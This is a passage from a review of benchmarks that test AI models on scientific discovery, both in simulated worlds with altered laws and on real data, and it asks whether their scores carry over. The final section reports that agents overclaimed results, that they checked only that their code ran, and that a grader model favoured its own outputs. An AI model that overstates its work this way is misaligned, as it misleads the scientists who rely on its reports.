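Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, distinguish the conditions an experimenter commands, the conditions that actually occur and the conditions the instruments record. Someone might set an incubator to 37°C and see 37°C on the display while the culture is at 35°C. If the culture then grows slowly, the cause could be the organism, the incubator or the thermometer. In most invented worlds, the commanded and actual conditions are identical, so the model never has to check whether the experiment it requested is the one that took place.

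*ChemDeduce* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has the most elaborate simulated laboratory among these tests. The model must identify an unlabelled sample of one of 200 real chemicals. It starts with the sample's appearance and can then request tests in ordinary language for up to ten rounds. A second language model runs the simulator, which checks each request against the equipment and safety rules, animates a robot arm and returns an observation. The simulator rejects any request for a corrosive reagent that doesn't mention goggles and gloves.

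Following laboratory procedure and drawing the right conclusion are separate skills, even in a simulation. Of the eight models, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the most chemicals (67.3%) and Kimi K3 the fewest (23.8%). Gemini 3.7 Flash identified more than twice as many chemicals as Kimi K3 but followed laboratory rules less reliably, with 71.9% of its operations complying compared with 79.5% of Kimi K3's.

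ChemDeduce presents observations as sentences, such as a statement that a solution turned purple. A person at a bench would first have to decide whether the tint was purple and whether a dirty test tube had caused it. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their laboratory has no contamination, ageing reagents, instrument drift, calibration error or manual handling. They also revised or removed chemical records that had conflicting test outcomes. SciGym's data are cleaner still, with no random error, many time points and a complete record of every substance.

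Designers can fix many of these gaps with more work. DiscoverPhysics already includes noise, Huang and colleagues have copied noise from real data, and Unsatz has hidden quantities, prices for experiments and sensors that record nothing useful. *ChemWorld* (Qiu, Li and Wang, 2026) provides a kit for building simulated chemical processes, including reactions, crystallization and distillation. An agent in one of these worlds has limited sample, time and instrument use, and isn't shown the laws that govern the materials. None of these tests combines noise, priced experiments, hidden causes, drifting instruments and raw signals, but the method allows it.

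### Finding out why something failed

Chinn and Malhotra describe eight ways in which scientists respond to a result that contradicts their theory. One is to change the theory. The other seven discount the result, for example by rejecting it, reinterpreting it or setting it aside for later, and each can be reasonable in the right circumstances. In an experiment with a metre stick and some weights, the only sensible response is to change the theory, because nothing else could be wrong.

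A test set in an invented world with trustworthy instruments doesn't capture the need to check for faulty equipment. In such a world, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly attributed the pull of invisible particles to noise and chaotic motion, but a physicist who saw a strange reading from a real detector would often be right to suspect the detector first. The test can therefore penalize a habit that is sound in a laboratory and reward a model that believes every reading.

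Qiu and colleagues built failure into ChemWorld, but their demonstration shows that it differs greatly from failure in a real laboratory. A scripted experiment tried to separate two liquid layers before they had formed. The simulator rejected the step, charged for the attempt and left the sample unchanged, and the next 18 steps went through normally. This makes each failure easy to trace, which helps researchers who study agents. In a real laboratory, a botched step often alters the sample without any error message, and the experimenter might find out only days later, when something else doesn't work.

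It would be fairly easy to make a simulator keep the damage from a failed step but withhold the message reporting the failure. The model would then have to work out from later readings that an earlier step had gone wrong. That kind of troubleshooting takes up a lot of laboratory time, and current tests barely measure it.

### Deciding when a result is good enough

Limited budgets test this skill to some extent. On average, 42.5% of the wrong identifications in ChemDeduce were premature, meaning the model named a chemical before it had enough evidence, and another 37.3% contradicted evidence it already had. Time pressure probably doesn't explain the premature answers, because the models didn't know exactly how many rounds they had. When Cai and colleagues raised the limit from 10 rounds to 20 for three of the weaker models, accuracy improved, but raising it again to 30 made little difference.

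Lorup adds long "campaigns", in which the model answers three, five, or eight or more linked questions about one hidden system. The model can't change an answer once given, and later stages build on earlier ones. In the longest campaigns, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 8 of 14 and the oracle solved 13. A research project is more like a campaign than a single puzzle, because an early conclusion that seemed good enough can undermine months of later work.

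In both tests, though, the designers decide what counts as good enough. Lorup shows the model the complete scoring rule at every turn so that it can't fail through a misunderstanding. Duan and colleagues withhold their scoring rule because scientists don't have one. Withholding the rule is closer to real research but makes failures harder to interpret.

### Can a simulator surprise its author?

Some gaps come from using a simulator with a known answer, so no amount of design time would close them. Chinn and Malhotra identified one in 2002. The designer has to program the causes in advance, so a learner can't test a variable the program doesn't contain.

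A simulator can produce surprises that its author did not put in, but the author still fixes the set of possible causes. A few simple equations can behave in ways their author never foresaw, and Ji and colleagues generate their worlds from random numbers without planning each one. Biologists once disagreed about a structure called the mesosome, which appeared when they stained cells for the microscope but not when they prepared them by freezing and fracturing, so the method of preparation was itself in question. A designer could include a misleading stain in a simulated microscope only if they had already thought of that possibility.

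A model may hardly be able to distinguish a long hidden list of possible causes from an open-ended one. The fact that the list is finite is probably not very important if the model has not seen the generator's worlds before. It becomes important once developers train models on the generator, because a model can then learn which kinds of causes the generator uses.

In Lorup's experiments, training a small model on one family of simulated laboratory tasks raised its success on unseen worlds from the same family from 22.1% to 72.1%. The trained model then beat DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a much stronger model, when both had the same limits on how much text they could generate. On a broader test of laboratory data analysis, where V4.1 Flash had a larger allowance, the small model scored 60.5% and V4.1 Flash scored 84.9%. The difference in allowance makes the comparison imperfect, but the small model's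 lead didn't extend far beyond the family of tasks it had trained on. An assessor would therefore want to know whether a high-scoring model had trained on tasks from the same generator as the test.

### Could designers generate a literature?

An invented field has no decades of contradictory papers, but language models can write papers cheaply. To go well beyond the short descriptions in Alien Biology, designers could simulate research groups that study the same world with different instruments, small samples and the occasional broken sensor, and that publish their findings. The papers would disagree for reasons the designers could trace. Chinn and Malhotra suggested a small version of this, a simulation in which different methods give conflicting results, but knew of nobody who had built one.

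A generated literature of this kind would test whether a model can search, compare sources and judge which methods to trust. That would be a real improvement and seems feasible with current models. But its errors would still come from a list the designers chose. Real papers also omit things for reasons nobody recorded. For example, a paper may leave out a step because everyone in the field took it for granted.

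Even if the generated literature were perfect, a model would have to read everything about an invented field during the task, whereas in a real field it can also connect findings from thousands of papers in its training data. A low score could therefore understate how useful the model would be in a well-studied field.

### Answers that somebody can check

Every task needs a correct answer that the model can express and the testers can verify. Lorup applies this strictly, rejecting any task in which the permitted experiments can't distinguish the right answer from a wrong one. Lorup cites Shetty and Braga-Neto, who found this fault in DiscoverPhysics, so some of the failures there may have been unavoidable. Cai and colleagues likewise kept only chemicals that their simulated laboratory could identify by at least one route. Duan and colleagues started with 1,096 published models and dropped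 some, including those in which sudden events change the system, partly because agents often got stuck trying to trigger the events.

These decisions are sensible for a fair test, but they guarantee that the problem can be solved with the available tools. Researchers have no such guarantee, and many real projects fail because the available tools can't solve the problem. Recognizing this early is a valuable skill, and it matters for estimates of danger because a model that can steer someone away from a hopeless approach saves that person months.

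Designers could test whether a model recognizes unanswerable questions by mixing in unsolvable worlds and giving credit for saying that the question can't be settled. To grade that answer, they would have to prove that two theories predict the same results in every permitted experiment. Xu and colleagues give a condition under which this holds. SciGym already includes some systems that its experiments may not fully determine, but its scoring gives no credit for saying so.

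The worth of a result is harder to check. *EurekaBench* (2026) has agents run long series of experiments in several real fields, including plasma physics and the flow of ice shelves. It scores the mechanisms they propose for predictive accuracy and for the scientific insight they yield. The agents beat human scientists on accuracy, so a test that scored only predictions would have ranked them first, but they fell well short of the scientists on insight.

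This limit matters less for assessing danger than for automating science, because a harmful project may need only reliable predictions, which can be tested well in invented worlds.

### Work without hands

No part of an invented-world score comes from handling a sample, and adding a detailed physical simulator doesn't necessarily change that. In ChemDeduce, a robot arm has to lower a dropper into the neck of a bottle with an accuracy of about a millimetre, and the simulator recalculates colours, bubbles and liquid levels in every frame. But the model under test only writes the request, and separate software works out how to move the arm.

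A designer could let the model control the arm, which would make the simulation a test of robotics, but the simulated materials would still be the main weakness. ChemDeduce uses handbook data and chemical calculations to determine when a sample changes colour, so the sample reacts as textbooks predict. Failures in a real laboratory often have causes that experienced people recognize but have never written down, and a designer can't program in know-how that nobody can express. Where basic physics determines the outcome, as when a liquid spills, a simulator can produce failures that nobody explicitly programmed. Living cultures are much harder to simulate because their behaviour depends on more than anyone can currently model.

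Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept simulations as evidence about planning and running code, but they require properly prepared specimens, sound measurements and independent confirmation for claims about the physical world.

A model's inability to do physical work matters less if a person or an automated laboratory does that work and the model only gives advice. The model would then need to diagnose problems from someone else's incomplete description. A simulator could test part of this skill with silent failures and vague reports, but only for the kinds of failure that its designers understand.

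### More realism brings back recall

Making the simple worlds more like real biology and chemistry would fill in some of what they leave out, but it could also let models answer from recall. The designers altered the laws to prevent this, and a model may have read about any realistic detail they restore.

Zhao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. Besides classical laws, SCIGAME includes relationships from 23 papers that appeared between April and September 2026, after the tested models' training data ended. These are the average shares of attempts in which nine models recovered the exact equation, real or altered, from a few observations the testers selected.

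| Source of the law | Real form | Altered form |
|---|---|---|
| Classical science | 58.6% | 0% |
| Papers from 2026 | 21.3% | 8.9% |

The gap between real and altered forms is far larger for the classical laws, which were certainly in the models' training data, but it remains for the new ones. A model trained on a field's literature can guess what a plausible new relationship in that field would look like. Altering a law also often makes it more complicated, so some of the remaining gap may come from that complexity rather than from prior knowledge.

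Altered classical laws were also harder for models than altered new ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiarity with a law keeps models from accepting evidence against it. If so, a task that alters a law in a familiar setting partly measures whether a model can override its prior knowledge. That skill is useful when a real organism behaves unexpectedly, but a model could explore unfamiliar systems well without it.

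Models rely heavily on recall in ChemDeduce. In one run, the model identified sodium salicylate in six rounds. It recalled that a purple colour with one reagent suggests a salicylate or a phenol, and that a yellow flame suggests sodium. It could not have inferred either fact from the evidence in the task. A chemist would have relied on the same knowledge, so the test is realistic, but its score doesn't separate what a model remembers from how well it investigates.

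SciGym falls in between. Its random codes hide the names, but a model might still recognize a well-known biological circuit from the way its concentrations rise and fall. All six models did better with experiments than without them, which shows that they used the evidence. But SciGym has no altered versions of its systems for comparison, so the results don't show how much recognition also helped.

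Realism also makes failures harder to explain. If a model misses an exponent in a noiseless two-variable world, it has either chosen bad experiments or analysed them badly, and a perfect program like Lorup's oracle can show which. In ChemDeduce, the eight models identified 81.7% of the chemical elements on average but only 25.6% of the amines and amides, a large family of nitrogen compounds. The gap may reflect weaker knowledge of amines and amides, less informative tests, or chemicals that are harder to tell apart. Replacing the language model that runs the simulator also changed accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. Xu and colleagues describe the same problem in physical laboratories, where a badly chosen experiment and a badly executed one both lower the same overall score.

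Long tasks have this problem even when the worlds are simple. On 84 of Lorup's harder tasks, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash solved 32 at its default effort, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens (small pieces of text) per response. It solved 57 at maximum effort with a limit 24 times as high. Someone who saw only the first result could easily have mistaken the effect of a low token limit for weak scientific reasoning.

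Designers can't avoid this trade-off, but they can measure it by building realistic worlds in pairs. ChemWorld makes this possible because it can change one hidden law while keeping the instruments, materials, budget and instructions the same. If a model did equally well in both versions, recall of that law would not explain its success. Designers could then add noise, faulty instruments and a literature one at a time to see which ones lower the score.

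The method gets harder to apply as worlds become more realistic. The parts of a living system depend on one another, so changing one reaction may produce an organism that couldn't survive. Qiu and colleagues have so far changed two chemical laws and checked the effects with scripted experiments. They report only one run by an AI agent, in a world with no counterpart under different laws. They did not set out to compare models or to show that their simulations match real chemistry.

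## Do scores in invented worlds go with scores on real scientific data?

Controlled changes to a simulator can show why a model fails there, but assessing danger also requires knowing whether the models that do well in simulators do well on real data. The most direct evidence comes from SciLaws-Bench, which Huang and colleagues built from the 118 problems in their memorization test. Each problem has one version with real data and another set in an invented world with an altered law. Fourteen models attempted both versions of every problem.

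### One problem in two versions

In the real-data version, the model gets a table of measurements, field observations or simulation output, with labelled columns. It has up to 30 turns to analyse the table with code and submit a formula. The testers then try the formula on withheld data, which may come from later years or lie outside the range of the table. In 52 of the problems, the withheld data come from groups that are not in the table. In one, a formula developed on 11 crystals has to describe how three other crystals bend light, with a few constants refitted for each.

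For most measures of error, the main score compares the submitted formula with the best published one:

score = 1 − ½ × (error of the submitted formula ÷ error of the published formula)

A formula as accurate as the published one scores 0.5, a perfect one scores 1, and one with at least twice the published error scores 0. A second score, for scientific validity, is the share of items the formula satisfies on a checklist drawn from the source papers. One item might be that a quantity never becomes negative. A formula with a lookup table hidden in its code scores 0 for validity.

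To create the altered version, several AI agents propose changes to a published formula, and a judge picks one that is simple and physically plausible. For example, the agents might add a term to a law for earthquake shaking to account for the energy that rock absorbs over distance. Huang and colleagues then fit the altered law's constants to the real data, so the invented world behaves roughly like the real one. The model starts with no data and chooses its own experiments. Its budget allows at least about as many data points as the real-data version supplies.

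The noise also comes from the real data. Huang and colleagues calculate the gap between each real measurement and the altered law's prediction. They subtract the average gap in each neighbourhood, because a consistent gap suggests an error in the law and not random scatter. When a model asks for a reading, the simulator takes the law's value and adds a leftover gap, r, picked at random from nearby measurements:

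reading = F(x) + α·r

The factor α shrinks the noise wherever it would otherwise hide the law. It equals 1 or √(v_F / 9v_r), whichever is smaller, where v_F is the variance of the law's values and v_r is the variance of the noise. If v_F is 9 and v_r is 4, α is 0.5. The noise variance falls from 4 to 1, and the law accounts for 90% of the total variation. These worlds are more realistic than those with no noise, but they can be much less noisy than the data they imitate.

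In the altered version, a language model scores how much of the hidden law the submitted formula contains. The formula gets 0.25 for the right variables or trends, 0.5 for the published form, 0.75 for the published form plus most of the added terms, and 1 for the complete law. Five human experts checked 135 of these scores. Their consensus matched the language model's score in two thirds of cases and was within one level of it in 98.5%.

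A model can still earn half the marks in the altered version by recalling the published formula. The models recovered the published form in 92% of attempts at problems whose formula every model had memorized, and in 61% of attempts at problems whose formula no model had memorized. They recovered the complete altered law in only 12 to 13% of attempts, whether or not they had memorized the original.

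GPT-5.5 did better on the real version of one problem and on the altered version of another. On the real record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, it submitted a cubic trend with three seasonal waves and scored 0.78, beating a published formula with 12 constants. In the altered version, carbon dioxide rose exponentially. GPT-5.5 tried an exponential curve but submitted a quadratic, which tracks the readings but is the wrong kind of formula, and it scored 0.25. On the problem of how crystals bend light, it recovered the complete altered law but scored only 0.21 on the real data.

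### Model rankings carry over, but results on single problems do not

These are the average scores, as percentages.

| Model | Real data: accuracy | Real data: validity | Altered law: structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 78.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46.1 | 74.6 | 50.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.8 | 74.2 | 52.1 |
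| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.9 | 80.2 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 44.0 | 81.3 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 43.8 | 72.7 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.7 | 77.0 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 40.6 | 74.1 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1 | 80.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 37.2 | 72.5 | 42.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

Across the 14 models, accuracy on real data correlates at 0.83 with structure scores in the altered worlds, well above the roughly 0.5 that Vaccaro and colleagues would require of a safe stand-in task.

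Fourteen models are too few for a precise estimate. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.53 to 0.94. But six come from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two from DeepSeek, and treating related models as independent makes an estimate look more precise than it is. The real interval is probably wider. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem in a collection of more than 4,000 models, many of which are modified copies of a few originals.

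GPT-4o-mini scored far below the other 13 models, but this outlier alone doesn't explain the high correlation, which is still 0.83 without it and 0.87 without GPT-6 as well. The correlation with validity depends more on GPT-4o-mini, falling from 0.73 to about 0.6 without it.

The altered worlds are much less useful for ranking models of similar ability. The six models from Kimi K3 to Qwen3.7-Max in the table are within four points of one another on real data, and their altered-world and real-data scores have a correlation of about −0.4. Six models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but an assessor shouldn't read much into a difference of two or three points.

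Part of the 0.83 may come from the test's set-up, because a set-up that suits some models better than others raises or lowers a model's scores in both versions together. Every model used the same software, and medium effort if it had an effort setting. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.5 but scored about 10 points lower in both versions. In SCIGAME, where Zhao and colleagues used different software and a high effort setting, it did slightly better than GPT-5.5 at predicting recently published laws and their altered versions from experiments it chose, but worse on altered classical laws.

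Another comparison of artificial and real tasks had a similar result. *SciCoQA* (2026) tests whether models can spot places where a scientific paper and its computer code disagree. Some of the disagreements are real, and the testers inserted the others. Success rates on the real and inserted disagreements correlate at 0.98 across models, excluding the GPT-5 family, which was slightly off the trend. The paper recommends using the inserted disagreements to compare models and the real ones to measure how well a model performs.

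Comparing problems instead of models gives a different result. Across the 118 problems, GPT-6's real-data scores and altered-law scores correlate at only 0.06 (95% interval roughly −0.12 to 0.24). Whether GPT-6 recovered a problem's altered law is therefore almost no help in predicting how well it did on that problem's real data.

The correlation could well be this low (0.06) even if the two versions draw on the same skill. A real-data score depends partly on how good the published formula is, because a nearly perfect formula is hard to beat. The altered-law score depends on which terms the designers added. Each score also comes from a single run, and chance differences between runs weaken a correlation.

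Results for broad kinds of task may carry over to real data better than results for single problems. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) tested how well models analyse artificial and real datasets. On the artificial data, models did best at describing the variables and worse at choosing assumptions or constructing a mechanism. The order of difficulty was broadly the same on the real data.

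Still, the 0.06 is a reason not to interpret invented-world scores topic by topic. A high score on altered chemistry problems would be evidence that the model is strong overall, but not that it is especially good at chemistry.

### A large gain that did not carry over

GPT-6 scored 14.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the altered laws (95% interval 8.9 to 19.7). On real data, its accuracy rose by only 1.2 points (−1.5 to 4.0) and its validity by 1.1 points (−2.9 to 4.9). Both intervals include zero, so neither gain is established. A straight line fitted to all 14 models predicts an accuracy gain of about 10 points.

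GPT-6 may have improved at something that helps only in the altered worlds, such as choosing experiments or finding an extra term in a formula. The real data may also have left it little room to improve. Random scatter limits how accurate any formula can be, and nobody knows what that limit is for each problem. Some problems clearly left room, such as one about the efficiency of cooling equipment, on which GPT-5.5 scored 0.81. An assessor who had seen only the altered worlds would have reported a big advance in scientific ability, which the real data neither confirm nor rule out.

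Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of success on real data. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models whose formulas for the same problem differed in accuracy. The more accurate formula was also more scientifically valid in 53.6% of 9,279 pairs, counting ties in validity as half, which is barely better than chance. On a nuclear physics problem, Qwen3.7-Max produced the most accurate formula, but that formula had a second peak that was absent from the data.

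Formulas fitted to real data can fail outside the sampled range, as they do in invented worlds. In a particle physics problem, GPT-5.4-mini found several formulas that fit 37 measurements about equally well, but their predictions at the far end of the withheld range varied from 0.09 to 1.02. The formula it chose scored 0.44, and eight of the 14 models scored zero.

Both versions seem to require choosing the right formula to submit. Huang and colleagues scored the formulas each model had tried on the 66 real-data problems without groups. GPT-5.4-mini's best attempt beat its final answer by an average of 0.14. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the difference was only 0.03 to 0.04. Several models had equally good best attempts but very different final scores. GPT-5.5 made the same kind of mistake in the invented carbon dioxide world when it tried an exponential and then submitted a quadratic. Someone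 able to test a weak model's suggestions could therefore find it more useful than its score implies.

### The general capability problem

The correlation of 0.83 between the two versions of SciLaws-Bench could come from general capability rather than anything specific to scientific discovery. General capability is what researchers call the common factor behind models' tendency to do well on many benchmarks if they do well on one. A model with more of it should do better on both versions, just as it should do better at coding.

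Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. The averages above give a rank correlation of 0.85 between the altered-law and real-law versions of SciLaws-Bench. The two versions therefore rank models only slightly more similarly than two typical benchmarks from the same category do.

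The share of variation in scores that a single common factor explains depends on the models and benchmarks studied. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it is about half. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), it is 90% for 19 models on five well-known benchmarks. The choice of models matters because, as Epoch AI points out, models from 2019 will score below models from 2025 on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlations between benchmarks.

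The standard way to remove a common factor is a partial correlation, which measures how closely two scores agree once each has been adjusted for a third. With A for the altered-law score, R for the real-data score and G for general capability, the formula is

r(A,R given G) = (r_AR − r_AG × r_RG) / √[(1 − r_AG²)(1 − r_RG²)]

If A and R each correlate at 0.9 with general capability, the numerator is 0.83 − 0.81 = 0.02 and the denominator is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the partial correlation is about 0.1. Among models of equal general capability, an assessor could then learn almost nothing about a model's performance on real data from its score in the altered worlds.

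The value of 0.9 is hypothetical, since SciLaws-Bench has no separate measure of general capability. It is plausible because it matches the median correlation between Epoch AI's overall capability index and the individual benchmarks, although the index is built from those benchmarks and so has to agree with them to some extent. The partial correlation is very sensitive to this value. Kearns describes an earlier study in which benchmarks had an average loading of 0.81 on a general factor, meaning they correlated with it at about that level. Using 0.81 instead of 0.9 would give a partial correlation of about 0.5.

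Correlations between tasks can fall sharply after adjusting for each model's general ability. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared 45 models on document-reading tasks, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.09 after this adjustment. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses partial correlations and treats unadjusted ones as mostly trivial, since better models tend to do better everywhere.

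One likely part of general capability is the share of published formulas a model has memorized. Adjusting for that share in SciLaws-Bench lowers the correlation from 0.83 to 0.67, or to 0.79 without GPT-4o-mini. Memorization therefore explains some of the agreement, but probably not most of it. Differences in coding skill, persistence or general reasoning could explain the rest.

If an assessor only wants a rough forecast of how a new model will do on real data, a correlation is useful whatever its cause. But a general capability index might give the same forecast without an invented-world test. In the hypothetical case with correlations of 0.9, the index alone would account for 81% of the variation in real-data scores, and adding the altered-law score would raise that to 81.2%. With correlations of 0.81, the figure would rise from 66% to 74%, which might justify running the test.

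An invented-world score should remain informative as models improve if general capability is a single underlying ability, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" explanation. But general capability may instead be several abilities that companies improve together, which Epoch AI calls the "contingent" explanation. In that case, a developer could train a model heavily on invented worlds and raise its score there without making it any better with real data.

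Epoch AI finds some evidence for the contingent view. After general capability, the next pattern in its data is that some models are good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics. The five models that fit it best are all Anthropic's Claude models. Hardy and colleagues also find that, after adjusting for general capability, some kinds of training associated with better instruction-following were associated with slightly worse performance on a test of informal reasoning. Both patterns are small compared with the effect of general capability.

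Testing more models would help settle the question, but reliably detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 would take more than 80 independent models, and there may not be that many. An experiment might be more practical. Researchers could train some copies of a model on invented worlds, give other copies a similar amount of other training, and check whether the first group's scores on real data rise more. All the copies would start with the same general capability, so it couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

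### Real and altered laws under the same rules

Zhao and colleagues object that the two versions of SciLaws-Bench aren't directly comparable. In one, the model receives fixed data and the testers score its predictions. In the other, it chooses its own experiments and the testers score the structure of its formula. A difference between the two results could come from the law, the way the model gets its data, or the scoring.

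The objection is strong against comparing the levels of the two scores, and it is another possible explanation for the 0.06. It is weaker against the correlation across models, because a test can predict an outcome without resembling it.

SCIGAME avoids the problem because only the law differs between its two versions. On its laws from 2026 papers, the average model recovered the exact equation from four observations 21.3% of the time when the law was real and 8.9% when it was altered. The results that Zhao and colleagues list for the nine models have lower averages, about 17.0% and 8.6%, but the real laws were still easier.

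GPT-6 Astra's results on these recent laws show how the gap depends on evidence.

| Evidence available | Real law: accurate predictions | Altered law: accurate predictions | Real law: exact equation | Altered law: exact equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four observations chosen by the testers | 90.3% | 41.7% | 20.8% | 9.7% |
| Experiments chosen by the model | 100% | 98.6% | 19.4% | 16.7% |

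Many formulas can fit four observations, so a model has to choose among them partly by what seems plausible. Choosing a formula that resembles established science usually works in the real world, but it fails in an altered world where the designers have deliberately made the familiar formula wrong. A scientist with good instincts about real chemistry could therefore be at a disadvantage in invented chemistry.

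With enough experiments, GPT-6 Astra almost entirely overcame the disadvantage in its predictions. With a limit of eight, it predicted the altered laws accurately in only 30.6% of attempts when it chose the experiments, compared with 65.3% when the testers chose them. Most of the successful runs on altered laws used between 9 and 64 experiments. A simulator can run 64 experiments quickly, but in a laboratory they could take months.

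The main difficulty is thinking of the unfamiliar law. In another part of SCIGAME, the model receives a formula that blends the real and altered laws, (1 − s) × real + s × altered, and has to find out whether s is 0 or 1. GPT-6 Astra solved more than 95% of these tasks after one experiment. It readily gave up the familiar law once it had a specific alternative.

SCIGAME also supports the finding that models rank similarly on real and altered laws. When the nine models chose their own experiments, their rates of accurate prediction on real and altered recent laws correlated at 0.98, and their rates of exact recovery at 0.83. When they were given the four fixed observations instead, the correlation for exact recovery was 0.64. The sample is small, and five of the nine models are from OpenAI. General capability could also explain these correlations, as it could the SciLaws-Bench result.

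SCIGAME's results are also limited evidence about performance on real data, because the test simulates real laws from papers without noise and a model never sees an actual measurement. Its 44 sets of tasks are mostly physics, and the simulations simplify what the papers report. Zhao and colleagues ran each task three times per condition and regard small differences as uncertain. SciLaws-Bench has real data, but unlike SCIGAME, it uses different rules for its two versions. A stronger test would use real measurements and a noisy altered world, with the same method of collecting data and the same scoring in both.

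### The value of background information

Altering a law makes a model's knowledge both less useful and misleading. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) separates these effects by keeping the real laws and removing information that helps a model recognize them. It turns 97 physics problems into simulations with four levels of background information. The first level gives the model a full description of the situation and the variables. The second removes the description of the situation, the third also removes the meanings of the variables, and the fourth also removes their names, so mass and velocity might become "var_1" and "var_2". The equation is the same at every level, and the model can run up to 100 experiments.

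| Model | Full information | No description of the situation | No meanings | No names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 49.5% | 36.1% | 30.9% |
| o4-mini | 62.9% | 41.2% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.7% | 20.6% | 21.6% | 12.4% |

All three models are well out of date, so the percentages don't show what current models can do. The comparison between columns is more informative. Each model solved roughly half as many problems without the background information as with it, although the simulated physics was the same. In their successful runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini also used two to three times as many experiments at the last level as at the first. They had worked out much of the answer from the description, so without it they had to rely on measurement.

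Background mattered most in complicated problems. When the equation had ten or more variables, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini succeeded only with full information. If that is still true of newer models, a test that hides all background will understate what a model can do with complicated real systems that scientists have already described, of which biology has many.

Models sometimes solved a problem when given little information but failed when given more. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models used prior knowledge inconsistently. Some of these reversals could be chance, because each model attempted each problem only once at each level of information.

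The three models ranked in the same order at the first and last levels, but the differences between them shrank. Gemini 2.5 Flash led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 43 points with full information and by 19 without names. Much of its advantage came from making better use of what it was told about the problem, which a test without context would not have measured.

### What counts as real data here

The real-data problems in SciLaws-Bench don't involve hazardous research, and neither do the problems in SCIGAME and PhysGym. The 0.83 correlation is with finding formulas for subjects such as carbon dioxide levels and the optics of crystals. Applying it to pathogen or chemical weapons research assumes that success in those fields depends on the same abilities in similar proportions, which these benchmarks can't test.

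The data were also unusually easy to use. Huang and colleagues merged the tables, labelled the variables, and kept only problems with a public dataset, enough observations and an established formula that beat a simple baseline. A researcher who starts with raw files has to do most of that work before looking for a law, and may find that the data can't support one.

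## How do models fare when data are raw and conventions unstated?

Huang and colleagues cleaned and labelled the data in SciLaws-Bench before giving them to any model. Several newer tests leave that work to the model, which also has to choose a method and decide what the data can support. Three of them use tasks from working scientists.

In *SciWorkBench*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) built 98 tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics from published papers and researchers' own projects, after rejecting 549 other candidates. In one task, the agent receives 118 files about ruthenium oxide catalysts, including 26 worksheets and 72 measured curves. It has to decide which of five hypotheses best explains why some of the catalysts last much longer than others. The agent gets no instructions on which files matter or how to compare them.

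*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on requests that people had sent to a commercial platform for scientific agents. Each model received the first message from each of 178 randomly chosen sessions, along with any files the user had attached. Many of the messages specify the goal only partly, and none has a reference answer. The researchers dropped another 22 sessions because at least one model refused the request, so *K-Bench* lacks the results that someone assessing danger would most want to see, those for the requests closest to the companies' safety limits.

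*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, has 750 tasks about biology and drug development, written by 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience. More than half of the tasks come with files such as images, sequences or tables, and the models can search the internet.

| Test | Grader | Best results | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorkBench | GPT-5.6 Sol, with a rubric by experts for each task | GPT-5.6 Sol 57.4, Claude Opus 5 57.3 (of 100) | Wrong procedures, poor use of mixed evidence, little self-correction |
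| K-Bench | Three models, with one rubric for all tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol 8.0, Claude Opus 5 7.6 (of 10) | Overclaiming, missing files, shallow analysis |
| LifeSciBench | Automated grader, with a rubric by experts for each task | GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1% of tasks, GPT-5.5 25.7% | Attached files, exact outputs such as sequences |

The grading is a weak point. GPT-5.6 Sol graded SciWorkBench and also came first in it, by 0.07 points. It was also one of three graders in K-Bench, where it favoured its own work by 0.83 points even after an adjustment for its general strictness. The other two graders both put Claude Opus 5 first. The three broadly agreed on the order of the models but not on how good the work was. In K-Bench, a score of 8 means that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. Two graders gave two models an average of at least 8, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave none an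 average that high, and no human checked the grades.

None of these comparisons includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the scores probably understate what the best models can now do. The kinds of failure are more informative than the scores.

### Unfinished work and confident reports

Many of the failures have little to do with knowledge of a field. The graders in K-Bench found overclaiming, where a model claims more than its work supports, in 31.4% of their assessments. Every model scored higher for communication than for scientific accuracy, with averages of 7.3 and 6.2. Nearly half of the runs left no output file, and these scored lower on average, though a written answer was sometimes all the user needed. About one run in six stopped early, mostly because the model had filled its context window (the amount of text it can process at once), and none of those runs satisfied a majority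 of the graders.

Agents in SciWorkBench often checked that their code ran and their files existed, but not whether the results made sense. In one physics simulation, an agent varied several settings to show that its answer was stable. The answers were nearly identical, but the agent did not check whether the settings affected the calculation.

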